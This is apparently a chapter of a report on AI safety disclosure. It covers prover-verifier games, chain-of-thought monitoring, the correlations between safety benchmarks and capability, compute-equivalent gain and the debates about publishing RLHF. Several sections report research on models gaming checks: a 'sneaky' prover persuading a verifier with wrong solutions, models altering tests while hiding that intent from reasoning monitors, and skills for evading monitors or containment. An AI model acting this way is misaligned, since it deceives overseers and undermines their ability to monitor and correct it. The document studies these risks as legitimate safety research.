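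### Training a model to be easy to check

OpenAI tried another way to get reasoning that people can follow, without step labels. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, first trained a model only to get right answers to school mathematics problems. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became longer and stranger. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as training went on.

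The researchers then set up a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. The prover earns reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions when it plays the helpful role and with wrong ones when it plays the sneaky role. After each round, the researchers train a new verifier on solutions from all the earlier rounds, including the sneaky ones, so it gets better at spotting subtle errors. The helpful prover has to write solutions that the verifier can tell apart from convincing but wrong ones.

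Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, and contractors judged the helpful solutions more accurately and quickly. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as the original model's and correct much more often, but still correct less often than those of the model trained only for right answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax, which is an ordinary positive alignment tax. The method also depended on the verifier's size. A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's computing power worked, but one with a ten-thousandth made training unstable, and one as large as the prover did not become more robust.

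They suggested that a developer could avoid the tax by separating a model's reasoning from the explanation it gives to readers. The model could reason in any form and then write a clear proof. In a safety report on such a model, the developer would have to say which of the two texts it had trained to be clear.

### Reports of a universal verifier

A verifier that is hard to fool is also a good source of rewards. Before OpenAI released GPT-5, The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares to launch GPT-5, but big leaps are unlikely* summarised *Inside OpenAI’s Rocky Path to GPT-5*, an article by the technology news site The Information. By this account, OpenAI increasingly relied on a "universal verifier" that automatically rated a model's answers, even on subjective tasks such as creative writing. OpenAI had supposedly also used it for the model that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International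 Mathematical Olympiad.

OpenAI has not described such a system. In the system card for GPT-5, OpenAI says that the models learned to reason through reinforcement learning, but doesn't say where the rewards came from. In *How Confident Are You, ChatGPT?*, Akkus doubts that a universal verifier was the key to the olympiad result, because training with an imperfect verifier would encourage the model to fool it. The model's published solutions also contain remarks such as "seems hard", which suggest that it was judging its own progress. Akkus thinks OpenAI more likely rewarded the model for being confident when right and penalised it for being confident when wrong. This is also guesswork, based on interviews in which OpenAI's researchers avoided giving details.

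Under either explanation, the capability would have come from something safety researchers study. A universal verifier would be a tool for scalable oversight. Training a model to know how confident it should be is calibration, which Hendrycks and Mazeika recommended because they expected it to have little effect on capability. If Akkus is right, calibration had a large effect, and OpenAI had a commercial reason to say little about it.

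### How rewarding reasoning can hide motives

Developers gained a new use for written reasoning with the arrival of reasoning models. They can read it, or have another model read it, for signs that a model intends to cheat or deceive. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes this monitoring as potentially far more effective than watching a model's actions and outputs alone. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls it a unique but imperfect opportunity for safety and warns that it may be fragile.

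Training can change what a model writes in its reasoning without changing what it does. Suppose a model working on a faulty program writes that it will alter the test instead of fixing the fault, and the developer penalises that reasoning. The model can avoid the penalty either by fixing the program or by altering the test without mentioning it, and its reasoning earns the same reward either way. OpenAI found that models under enough pressure of this kind learn to hide their intent. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that developers should train only on the final output and never on the reasoning they use to catch misbehaviour.

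This reverses the original safety argument, in which DeepMind and OpenAI proposed rewarding reasoning that people endorse. The newer advice is to leave the reasoning alone so that people can see what the model would write without such rewards. The two positions are partly compatible, because a judge can check a false step in a proof but not a motive that the model has left out. OpenAI's original experiment also never trained the generator on the step scores. But any reward for reasoning encourages text that looks good to a judge, so a developer can't be sure that rewarding mathematical steps will change only the mathematics.

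Developers have broken the rule by accident. In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, OpenAI disclosed that it had scored the written reasoning of some models during training, though not GPT-5.5. It found no clear loss in how well people could monitor the affected models, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. OpenAI expects that enough training of this kind would make models harder to monitor, and still aims to avoid it. A reviewer at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

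Anthropic accidentally trained against its models' chain of thought more than once. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that such training makes it harder to tell how well aligned the models are, since evaluators may mistake deliberate misbehaviour for an accident if the reasoning looks innocent. Later models that learn from the reasoning of earlier ones could partly inherit the tendency to produce innocent-looking reasoning. The paper adds that Anthropic's risk report did not depend much on reading the models' reasoning, so protecting that reasoning had not been a priority.

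Outside monitors need to know about such training because written reasoning is one of the main things they look at. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties monitorability depends on are weakening in new models, some faster than the institute had expected.

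### Saying whether reasoning was trained on

A developer that discloses whether it trained on a model's reasoning is now sharing safety information, but also part of its training recipe. DeepSeek's report on R1 shares both in a few sentences. For general requests, the helpfulness reward scored only the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. The safety reward scored the reasoning as well, to catch harmful content there. Another reward encouraged the model to reason in one language, which made the text easier to read but slightly lowered performance.

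DeepSeek did train on R1's reasoning, but the most important detail is which reward affected it. The helpfulness reward gave R1 no incentive to make its reasoning look good, while the safety reward gave it an incentive to keep harmful thoughts out of the text. For someone monitoring R1, its reasoning is therefore less reliable as a sign of harmful intent than as a record of how it solved a problem. Deliberative alignment would need a different description, because the model imitates examples of reasoning before any reward applies.

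A useful disclosure would describe which rewards took the reasoning as input, what they favoured, and roughly how much of the training they affected. The developer could leave out the reward functions, the data and the settings. A rival would still learn whether the developer thought step rewards were worthwhile. That information was valuable before DeepSeek published its results, but is probably less valuable now.

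In most of the earlier examples, a regulator could make up for a missing description of the training by testing the finished model, but that is much harder here. Innocent-looking reasoning may come from a well-behaved model or from one that learned to leave things out. Even with full access to its own models, OpenAI could not completely rule out harm from its accidental training. An outside evaluator with only the finished model would have to rely on the developer's account of the training.

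## Measuring how much a safety method adds to capability

Alignment methods vary widely in how much capability they add. RLHF hardly changed Rufus-Air's mathematics scores, while step-by-step supervision made OpenAI's reward model much better at choosing correct solutions. If researchers could measure this effect reliably, a regulator might ask developers to describe low-scoring methods in full and let them withhold details of high-scoring ones. Researchers have proposed several measures, but mostly to guide research or forecast progress rather than to decide what developers should disclose.

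### Capability correlation

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely scores on safety tests track general capability. The title refers to presenting capability gains as safety progress. For example, a company that trains a larger model may find that it scores higher on a truthfulness test and advertise it as safer, despite having done no safety work.

The researchers first gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score. They took the models' results on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning, language and mathematics, and rescaled each test to the same average and spread. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of results on which the models differ most:

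capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here z is a model's rescaled result on a test and w is the weight of that test. This one score accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the results, so a model that did well on one test usually did well on the others. Scores ranged from −7.56 for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

Next they ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. When no models tie, the formula is:

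ρ = 1 − 6 × (d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The result is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Suppose five invented models have these results, with their ranks in parentheses:

| Model | Capability score | Truthfulness quiz | Resistance to jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
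| A | 4.1 (1) | 71% (2) | 55% (4) |
| B | 2.0 (2) | 74% (1) | 48% (5) |
| C | 0.3 (3) | 60% (3) | 80% (1) |
| D | −1.9 (4) | 52% (4) | 62% (3) |
| E | −4.5 (5) | 40% (5) | 70% (2) |

On the quiz, only A and B change places. The squared differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9, or 90%. A developer could expect a better quiz score just from building a more capable model. For jailbreaks, the squared differences are 9, 9, 4, 1 and 9, which add up to 32, so ρ = 1 − 192/120 = −0.6. The more capable models tend to be easier to trick, so a developer that wants a better score will probably have to work on jailbreak resistance directly.

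Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low. For comparison, they cite a correlation of 81.5% between the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, and their own capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. They scored every safety test so that higher means safer. These are some of the results from Ren and colleagues:

| Safety test | What it checks | Correlation with capability |
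|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, used in research on scalable oversight | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite tricks | −31.4% |
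| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on about half of the safety tests in the study rose closely with capability. The strong negative correlations on other tests are at least as important for safety, because they mean that more capable models flattered users more and knew more that could help someone build a weapon.

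The choice of formula can also decide whether a test tracks capability. Calibration, for example, has two common measures. One is the calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. The other is the Brier score, where lower is better, and which for a simple right-or-wrong question breaks down into two parts:

Brier score = (confidence − accuracy)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

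A model that is always 70% confident and right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A model that is always 95% confident and right 90% of the time is slightly overconfident, yet gets a better (lower) score of 0.0025 + 0.09 = 0.0925 because it is more accurate. Across the chat models, accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had a 95.5% correlation with the Brier score but only a 20.1% correlation with calibration error. A developer could therefore report a better Brier score as progress on calibration when its model had only learned more facts.

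### Doubts about the correlations

Capability correlations can depend heavily on which models a researcher includes. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines R-Judge, a test in which a model reads records of AI agents' actions and decides which are unsafe. The share of harmless records that a model correctly cleared had a correlation of 0.85 with MMLU on the first nine models, but 0.16 on 20 models. An apparent trade-off between two safety tests on seven models (a correlation of −0.64) disappeared on 18 (+0.02). When seven of the 18 were drawn at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. The 26 models in the 2024 study are a more reliable sample, but all are open models that are now old.

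A safety test's format can also affect its correlation with capability. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 tests and kept the 48 tests that gave usable rankings. For a group of tests on reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted agreement between two tests better than a shared subject did. Most of the tests behind the 2024 capability score are multiple choice, so a multiple-choice safety test may correlate with it partly because they share a format. TruthfulQA may be an example, since its correlation with capability was 81.2% in multiple-choice form but 32.8% when models wrote their own answers and a judge marked only whether they were true. When the answers also had to be informative, the correlation was 72.9%. A model can be truthful by declining to comment, so part of the drop from 81.2% to 32.8%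 comes from what the judge rewarded.

Desai and colleagues nevertheless confirmed part of the original finding. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with other tests of their own kind, though for privacy and unsafe behaviour the correlation was negative. They also explain how a bias test can end up measuring reasoning. One example is BBQ, which is often the only bias test that companies report for new commercial models. One of its questions mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly, and models' accuracy on BBQ did follow their results on reasoning tests more closely than their results on other bias tests.

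Researchers disagree about which tests measure capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how inclined models are to use dangerous capabilities, measured general capability with the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, where users vote for the better of two answers. It found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability. Ren and colleagues had classed the same leaderboard as a test of alignment, and found that its scores had a 62.1% correlation with capability.

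A rank correlation also ignores the size of the differences. If the five invented models had scored between 59.8% and 60.2% on the quiz, in the same order, the correlation would still be 0.9, even though a large gain in capability would barely change the score. *Safetywashing* mentions a test's slope, roughly how much its score rises with capability. When adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024) presented the work in *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the commenter nostalgebraist pointed out that the paper's methods section never defined the term.

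Finally, correlations across models reflect differences between developers as well as differences in capability. Wang and colleagues found that models from different developers could have similar knowledge scores but quite different safety scores. Correlations also vary by training stage. In the 2024 data, resistance to human-written jailbreaks correlated with capability at −79.2% among base models and −31.4% among chat models. Safety training may have weakened the link, in which case a test's correlation with capability could change whenever developers change their training.

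Even a perfectly stable correlation would be of limited use for deciding what to disclose, because it describes a test and not a training method. OpenAI's explanation of GPT-4o's flattery concerned the reward signals that also made the model useful, so developers may not be able to discuss sycophancy freely even though sycophancy tests correlate negatively with capability. The low correlation for calibration error shows only that the more accurate models were not much better calibrated than the others. Training a model to be calibrated might still change its capability, so Akkus's theory about OpenAI's olympiad model could be right.

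### Testing before and after

Testing the method itself is more direct. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend that researchers record a method's effect on both its safety goal and general capability. In their example, a researcher starts with model A and could produce either model B, which is safer than A and about as capable, or model C, which is safer and more capable than A. They regard B as the clearer improvement.

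Training on STAR-1, a small set of safety-reasoning examples, made models much safer and barely lowered their reasoning scores, so by this standard it comes close to producing model B. Each model was compared with itself before the training, so differences between developers or model sizes could not explain the result.

Ren and colleagues doubted that researchers would keep making such comparisons. Early work on image classifiers used safety metrics that adjusted for general accuracy, but later papers went back to raw scores, which anyone could raise by using a better classifier. Ren and colleagues preferred tests that are hard to improve through capability alone. Their objection is weaker for a regulator, which could require the comparison instead of relying on convention.

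A safety score can also rise because a model has lost skill. AgentHarm gives AI agents harmful tasks that take several steps and scores how much of each task they complete, so, as Wang and colleagues note, an agent that tries to do harm and fails counts as safe. A training method that made an agent clumsier would improve its score without making it less willing to do harm. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) states the general point in its title, and adds that researchers have usually defined safety as refusing harmful questions, though some now also ask whether the answer is helpful. A before-and-after comparison should therefore also cover needless refusals. STAR-1 looks less impressive by that measure because it made one small model refuse far more harmless requests.

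Researchers also have to choose which safety tests to use, and no small set covers all of safety. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) used the *Safetywashing* data and code to pick tests that correlate only weakly with capability, including tests of sycophancy, calibration and resistance to jailbreaks. Three jailbreak tests agreed closely, but many of the others had little correlation with one another, so a method could do well on one test and do nothing for the rest.

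A safety method can lower capability in small models and raise it in large ones, as Anthropic's early RLHF did. A developer that tested that method only on a small model would have recorded a loss in capability, even though its larger main product had gained. Testing at full size is expensive. When a developer trains for safety and capability in the same run, it also has no model from before safety training to compare against, so it would have to train a second model without the safety rewards.

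### Compute-equivalent gain

Percentage points on different tests are hard to compare. Five extra points may be easy to get on one test and nearly impossible on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, therefore converted improvements into computing power. They asked how much more computation a developer would have to spend on pretraining to get the same improvement without the method:

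compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Here C is the compute used to pretrain the model with the method, and C′ is the compute needed to pretrain a model that performs equally well without it. If matching the model's performance without the method takes five times as much compute, the gain is 5.

For OpenAI's step-by-step verification, they estimated a gain of about 8. Step labels had improved the choice of solutions by about 8 percentage points over labels on final answers. With final-answer labels alone, a model pretrained with roughly 200 times as much computation did 20 points better than the smaller one, at 72% instead of 52%. If every point costs the same multiple of computation, the gain is:

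200^(8/20) ≈ 8

This estimate is sensitive to small errors. An improvement of 7 points would have given a gain of about 6, while an improvement of 9 points would have given a gain of about 11. The assumption about cost is also based on only two model sizes.

The method used about 0.001% as much computation as pretraining. Labour was the larger expense, since people would have needed more than 1,100 hours to label 800,000 steps, even at five seconds a label.

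The figures for InstructGPT vary far more. Davidson and colleagues estimated a combined gain of more than 3,900 at following instructions, multiplying a gain of more than 30 from supervised examples by one of more than 130 from RLHF. They considered this figure too optimistic because InstructGPT was trained to satisfy the same human preferences that the comparison measured. The gain was more than 130 on TruthfulQA and two summarising tests, and there was none on many other language tests.

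The figure is also high because pretraining is a poor way to teach a model to follow instructions. When extra computation hardly helps, almost any method that works will have an enormous compute-equivalent gain. Some of the other estimates are implausible for similar reasons. One model was trained on carefully cleaned scientific papers and took a majority vote over many answers, and the formula gave it a gain of 1,200,000 on one mathematics test.

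Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own. They had little confidence in individual estimates but thought them informative as a group. Developers had not always trained the models they compared in the most efficient way, and researchers tend to publish the tests on which their method looks best. When Davidson and colleagues checked the gains from asking a model to reason step by step, they found smaller gains on more recent models. A gain of 8 in mathematics also improves a model less overall than eight times the pretraining, which would make it better at nearly everything.

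The gain may also depend on the size of the model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) therefore treats the gain as a function of computation, f(C), instead of a single number. A developer that would have used computation C with the old method needs only C / f(C) with the new one. Suppose f is 2 for a small training run and 10 for a very large one. The published method would then help a leading competitor far more than a university. A regulator that relied on a single figure from small experiments would underestimate the competitor's gain.

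### The dual-use ratio

A method that adds a lot of capability may still be worth spreading if it adds even more safety. *Dual-Useness is a Ratio*, a forum post, argues that people should stop asking whether a method counts as alignment or capability work and compare how much it does of each:

dual-use ratio = acceleration of AI progress / added safety

A lower ratio is better. The post gives RLHF as an example of both kinds of work. It objects that RLHF helps a lot with the alignment companies need to sell their products, but much less with keeping a superintelligent system from killing everyone. AE Studio could accept the same ratio but disagree about the values in it, since it thinks companies would have advanced quickly anyway.

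The post gives no figures, and nobody appears to have measured the ratio for any method. One difficulty is that capability gains and added safety have no common unit. Step-by-step supervision is a fair test because it has about the best data available. If developers quadruple the computation in their largest training runs every year, a compute-equivalent gain of 8 would be worth a year and a half of progress, though only in mathematics. For added safety, the nearest figure is the drop of 8.6 percentage points that DeepMind found in correct answers with faulty reasoning. The ratio would then be a year and a half per 8.6 points, but nobody could judge whether that was good or bad without knowing how much those points reduce the chance of a disaster.

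Nobody can observe the acceleration directly either, because that would require knowing when other developers would have found the method on their own. A simpler ratio, the gain in capability scores divided by the gain in safety scores, avoids this problem but is unstable when the change in capability is small. If a method adds 40 points of safety and 1 point of capability, the ratio is 1 to 40, and a measurement error of one point could double it or reduce it to zero. For methods like STAR-1, which lower capability slightly, the ratio is negative, and a method that lowered capability more would appear better.

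### Using the numbers to classify a disclosure

A regulator could not classify a disclosure with any of these numbers alone, because they describe tests and methods, and the regulator has to decide about particular details. OpenAI published its step supervision method in a paper with all 800,000 labels, but it could have left out the labels or described the method in a single sentence. The compute-equivalent gain is about 8 for all three disclosures. But the labels saved rivals the work of making their own, while the sentence would have given them only an approach to try.

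Before-and-after results could still help a regulator check a developer's reasons for withholding information. Suppose a company won't describe its refusal training because the description would show others how to make models more capable. The regulator could ask how the model scores on a range of capability tests with and without that training. If the scores are nearly the same, the company's stated reason is weak, though it might still have a commercial reason. If the scores differ greatly, the company probably has something to protect, and the regulator would need to find out which details cause the difference. The regulator should choose the tests in advance and ask for repeated runs, since a company that wants to keep a method secret would benefit from showing a large effect on capability.

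Capability correlation is more useful for judging the results in a safety report. If a company's main evidence of progress is a higher score on a test like TruthfulQA, a regulator could ask whether the new model is safer than an equally capable one would be.

A fixed limit on compute-equivalent gain would work badly. Most of the methods that Davidson and colleagues surveyed had gains above 5. Asking a model to reason step by step had a gain of more than 9 on many tests, but every developer already knows that technique, so a report describing it would not help a rival. The value of a disclosure depends on what its readers already know and how soon they would have found out the rest, and no test of a model can measure either.

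## Whether publishing an alignment method speeds up capability work

In early 2023, shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT, safety researchers argued in detail about how soon others would have found RLHF. Paul Christiano, who had worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, defended that work against colleagues who thought it had brought dangerous AI closer. They were mostly arguing about whether anyone should have done the research, so their arguments need some adjustment before they apply to publishing a method, and more before they apply to a report that a regulator requires.

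### Christiano's defence of RLHF

When Christiano started at OpenAI, most machine-learning researchers thought it was impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. He wanted to show that it could work, so that researchers could move on to harder problems, such as supervising work that people can't easily check.

Christiano expected that others would have developed RLHF anyway, because companies would have had more and more reason to train models on what people wanted. Safety researchers are also few and aren't trying to speed AI up, so their accidental contributions should usually be a small part of total progress. And RLHF had substitutes. Training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and cruder methods could fix many of the obvious problems.

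Christiano also thought that holding back RLHF would have had drawbacks. Without it, people would have underestimated what their models could do, and progress would have been slower for a while, then faster and more abrupt once they noticed. Researchers call this unused ability a capability overhang. Christiano expected most effective safety work to happen on systems close to being dangerous, and preferred to approach that point without a sudden jump.

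In a footnote added later, Christiano guessed that this work and early work on language models had together sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years, and had perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He called both figures wild guesses. They are consistent with each other, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

### What ChatGPT was worth

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed. Habryka thought RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Habryka also thought ChatGPT had been worth about $10 billion of extra investment in capability research, because it started a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. Christiano replied that the underlying model had improved too, that ChatGPT was much easier to use than its predecessors, and that the public had not noticed how good language models already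 were. Christiano thought a chatbot trained to imitate good conversations would have had much the same effect.

There was little evidence on that point. OpenAI had trained one model on answers that reviewers rated highly and a later one with RLHF, and Christiano had seen comparisons in which the RLHF model was only modestly better. Habryka pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, calling it economically unviable because it behaved so badly in early 2023. One outsider guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Another commenter thought Microsoft had just trained it poorly, since other models without RLHF did not repeat themselves in the same way.

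Habryka and Christiano disagreed less than it first appeared. Habryka guessed that total investment in AI was $200–500 billion a year, so another $10 billion would increase it by only 2–5%, which Christiano was probably willing to accept. Christiano then estimated that powerful AI would have arrived 1–4 weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. Habryka estimated 8–16 weeks, partly because he expected the new money to go more directly into building very general AI than most investment did.

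These estimates all concern the effect of releasing ChatGPT. OpenAI had developed RLHF itself, so the estimates are little help in judging what other companies gained from its papers. Publication may have had little effect at first. OpenAI published its first results on human feedback in 2017, yet Habryka wrote that by the time of ChatGPT no other capability-focused laboratory except Anthropic, which employed many of the same people, had set up its own RLHF training. If so, rivals had known the idea for years without thinking it worth the trouble, and ChatGPT may have done more than any paper to change their minds.

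Another commenter objected that if others would have built RLHF anyway, Christiano's work on it had done no good either. Christiano answered that doing something sooner, or differently, still matters. Redundancy (the likelihood that others would soon do the same work) therefore reduces both the benefits and the harm of research. It also makes disclosure less harmful, but not less useful, because a regulator needs to know how a particular company trained a particular model even if other companies have discovered the same method.

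### Whether small gains compound

In February 2023 the AI safety company Conjecture published a rebuttal, *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*. It argues that few researchers work at the cutting edge and that they had been under little market pressure before ChatGPT, so an idea that seems obvious to one of them may not occur to the others for some time. It also argues that progress is roughly exponential in its early stages, so a small gain now can bring a catastrophe much closer, and that if every alignment researcher excused a small acceleration, the effects would add up.

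The claim about exponential growth is mistaken, as a commenter on *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* pointed out. Suppose capability doubles every T years, and a newly published method raises it at once by a fraction g. Any later level of capability then arrives earlier by:

time saved = T × log₂(1 + g)

If capability doubles every year and the method adds 10%, reaching any given level takes about 0.14 years, or 50 days, less. The time saved is the same whether the dangerous level is two years away or twenty, even though the difference in capability with and without the method keeps growing.

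A second commenter noted that Conjecture could still be right if growth is faster than exponential. For example, if the rate of progress is proportional to the square of capability, the same 10% gain removes one-eleventh of the remaining time, or one year if the dangerous level is eleven years away. This might happen if AI systems do more and more of the research. Nobody in the discussion showed which growth curve fits AI progress better.

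Conjecture's argument about overhangs includes a more useful example of the effects of disclosure. Conjecture says that for a few years, only a small circle around AI Dungeon, a text adventure game run on language models, knew about prompting a model to reason step by step. Once the technique became public, AI companies trained their models to reason this way, which made them considerably more capable. Conjecture believes the delay drastically slowed progress, though the first commenter asked what evidence it had for that. Even so, the technique needs no data or settings, so anyone who heard about it could try it within a minute. But people discovered it by playing with a model, not from a safety report.

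A later case suggests that secrecy doesn't always delay competitors for long. OpenAI did not publish the training recipe for its reasoning model o1, so outsiders had to guess. *Jesse Hoogland's Shortform* described several hypotheses, some of them elaborate. A few weeks later DeepSeek released R1, which suggested to Hoogland that o1 might use the simplest possible approach, guessing and checking, without reward models that score each step. Competitors already had the necessary parts and had seen from o1 that the goal was reachable. A smaller model trained on R1's outputs then beat GPT-4o on several hard mathematics tests, so what DeepSeek released was more useful to small developers than a description of the method would have been.

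### The technology tree

In 2023, the alignment researcher Charlie Steiner proposed another way to think about these effects, using something like the technology tree in a strategy game, where each discovery makes others possible. Steiner argued that a ratio of capability to alignment, like the dual-use ratio, summarises a decision about research but does not help anyone reason about it.

In Steiner's game, players unlock technologies in a tree, and a technology is quicker to unlock if they already have its prerequisites. Some technologies at the far end of the tree are safe versions of superintelligent AI, and others are dangerous versions. As soon as anyone unlocks a version, the most reckless researchers start building it, so humanity wins only if a safe one comes first. Some players want to unlock as much as possible, some want profit, some want the nearest version of superintelligence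 whether or not it is safe, and some want a safe version but have trouble coordinating.

In this model, a technology is good if being given it would improve humanity's chances, given what the players have already unlocked and how they behave. Whether a result is good can therefore change from year to year. Steiner calls a technology dual-use if it is an important prerequisite for both good and bad technologies, which is a different test from whether it raises safety and capability scores today. Steiner worried more about research that unlocks an entirely new capability than about alignment research that makes existing products 5% better.

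The effect of publishing an alignment method depends on which readers have the other resources needed to use it. A method for scalable oversight, for example, could help a company with a strong model and plenty of computing power both supervise its systems and train better ones, but a company with neither couldn't use the method even with a full description.

Steiner also gave a reason to doubt the common argument that a few hundred alignment researchers can't make much difference among hundreds of thousands of people working on AI. Steiner counted only about 50 papers on robustness in deep learning at a leading conference in 2022, so one good paper was a fiftieth of that year's work. Most of those papers concerned present-day products. For the kind of robustness that matters to very powerful AI, Steiner guessed that the effective number of competitors was about ten. That number is presumably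 higher now, because many more people take very powerful AI seriously. The general point still holds. Safety researchers often choose problems because others neglect them, and on those problems fewer people are likely to do the same work.

In the basic game, all the players share one tree, but companies keep secrets from one another, so applying the game to disclosure requires a separate tree for each company. A report then matters to a rival only if it unlocks something the rival can build on and hasn't already reached.

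### Who receives an idea

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, argued in 2024 that no technical advance in AI safety is safe in itself, because its effects depend on who receives the idea and what they do with it. A model that follows its users' intentions will help a user who intends to build a dangerous system. Tools for interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) help developers understand what they are building, which can also help them build it faster. Critch thought advances in safety and alignment almost always bring powerful AI closer, because companies immediately use them in their products and their own programming tools. He didn't think this was always bad, since an earlier arrival can sometimes be safer.

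The claim that interpretability work "almost always" speeds up capability work is hard to confirm. In an earlier discussion, one researcher could not name a leading model that interpretability work had made more accurate. The work may still help less directly, such as by saving engineers time, but the researcher's answer suggests that "almost always" may be too strong if the claim refers to a noticeable speedup.

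*Anti-Slop Interventions?*, a forum post about low-quality AI research, describes a more general caution that has been common among safety researchers. On this view, they should keep most research secret or disclose it carefully, because it has implications for both safety and capability. Critch's argument supports careful disclosure more than secrecy. Someone who publishes a paper can't choose its readers and has to consider what the least careful of them might do. A developer that sends a confidential report to a regulator has far fewer readers to consider, although it still has to consider whether they can keep a secret.

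### The 2026 dispute over skills for alignment research

In 2026 a similar argument began about AI systems that might do alignment research themselves. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2026) presents three tests of "conceptual reasoning", meaning reasoning about questions that nobody can settle by experiment or proof, such as many questions about how to govern AI. In the main test, models rate 1,461 arguments against positions in philosophy, decision theory and AI risk, and score well if they agree with experts.

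Cooper and colleagues, at Redwood Research and Anthropic, think the outcome may depend on how soon AI can help reduce AI risks compared with how soon it acquires dangerous abilities, and that researchers might influence this timing by selectively improving the relevant skills. MATS's *Caspar Oesterheld (Redwood, conceptual reasoning capabilities)*, a research programme's page for prospective fellows, gives the aim as improving skills that companies' ordinary training is unlikely to help much, or might even damage by making models flatter users.

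A critic on LessWrong objected to this general strategy and argued that today's models are poor at AI research for some of the same reasons they are poor at alignment research, including weak judgement and unreliability on tasks without a known answer. A method that removed these weaknesses for alignment would probably remove them for capability work too. The critic's main example was asking models to think step by step, which looked like a narrow way to get better answers but led to reasoning models. The critic also thought that even vague details of a technique can be enough for others to reproduce it. Better reasoning would also not help much if people could not trust the models to do alignment research honestly.

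One researcher who builds such datasets replied that companies already train so hard for general skills, such as programming and AI research, that outsiders can add very little. Outsiders can add more to neglected skills. For example, someone who speaks Ainu, a language with few speakers left, could make a model much better at debating ethics in Ainu without much improving its ability to debate ethics in general. The researcher had also heard from people who work on capabilities that training on one kind of task usually doesn't carry over far at small scales, and that a philosophy dataset would be too remote from what their customers do.

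The critic doubted that three claims could all be true: that outsiders can easily improve these skills, that the skills overlap with general capability, and that companies have already found the easy gains in capability. The Ainu example largely answers this objection, because easy gains can remain in a skill that nobody has worked on. But neither side had measured whether philosophy is as separate from AI research as Ainu is from ethics. A direct test would be to train one copy of a model on conceptual arguments and compare its AI research ability with that of a copy without that training.

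The researcher was more worried about skills that would help an AI system escape human control but have little commercial use, such as finding flaws in containment measures. Companies aren't trying to train these skills, so a small outside contribution could make a large difference, and the argument that publication is redundant doesn't apply. Safety reports often have to cover these skills. Explaining exactly how a model evaded a monitor may give rivals no commercial advantage, but the developer may still have a good reason to leave out the details.

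### Ideas spread differently from data

Both sides of the 2026 dispute agreed that techniques tend to carry over from one subject to another, so the researcher preferred to make datasets and tests, or to adapt existing techniques to philosophy, rather than invent new training methods. Hoogland (2025), in *SLT for AI Safety*, similarly holds that alignment and capability training use the same kinds of model and optimiser and differ mainly in the choice of training data.

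Following the advice to disclose an idea but withhold the data may still speed up capability work. Data is usually the most expensive part for a rival to reproduce, but training on safety data mostly affects safety. Amazon's RLHF on Anthropic's public prompts, for instance, barely changed Rufus-Air's mathematics scores. An idea is easy to copy, and a developer that reads about a better way to train a model to refuse weapons requests may be able to use the same method to train a model to program.

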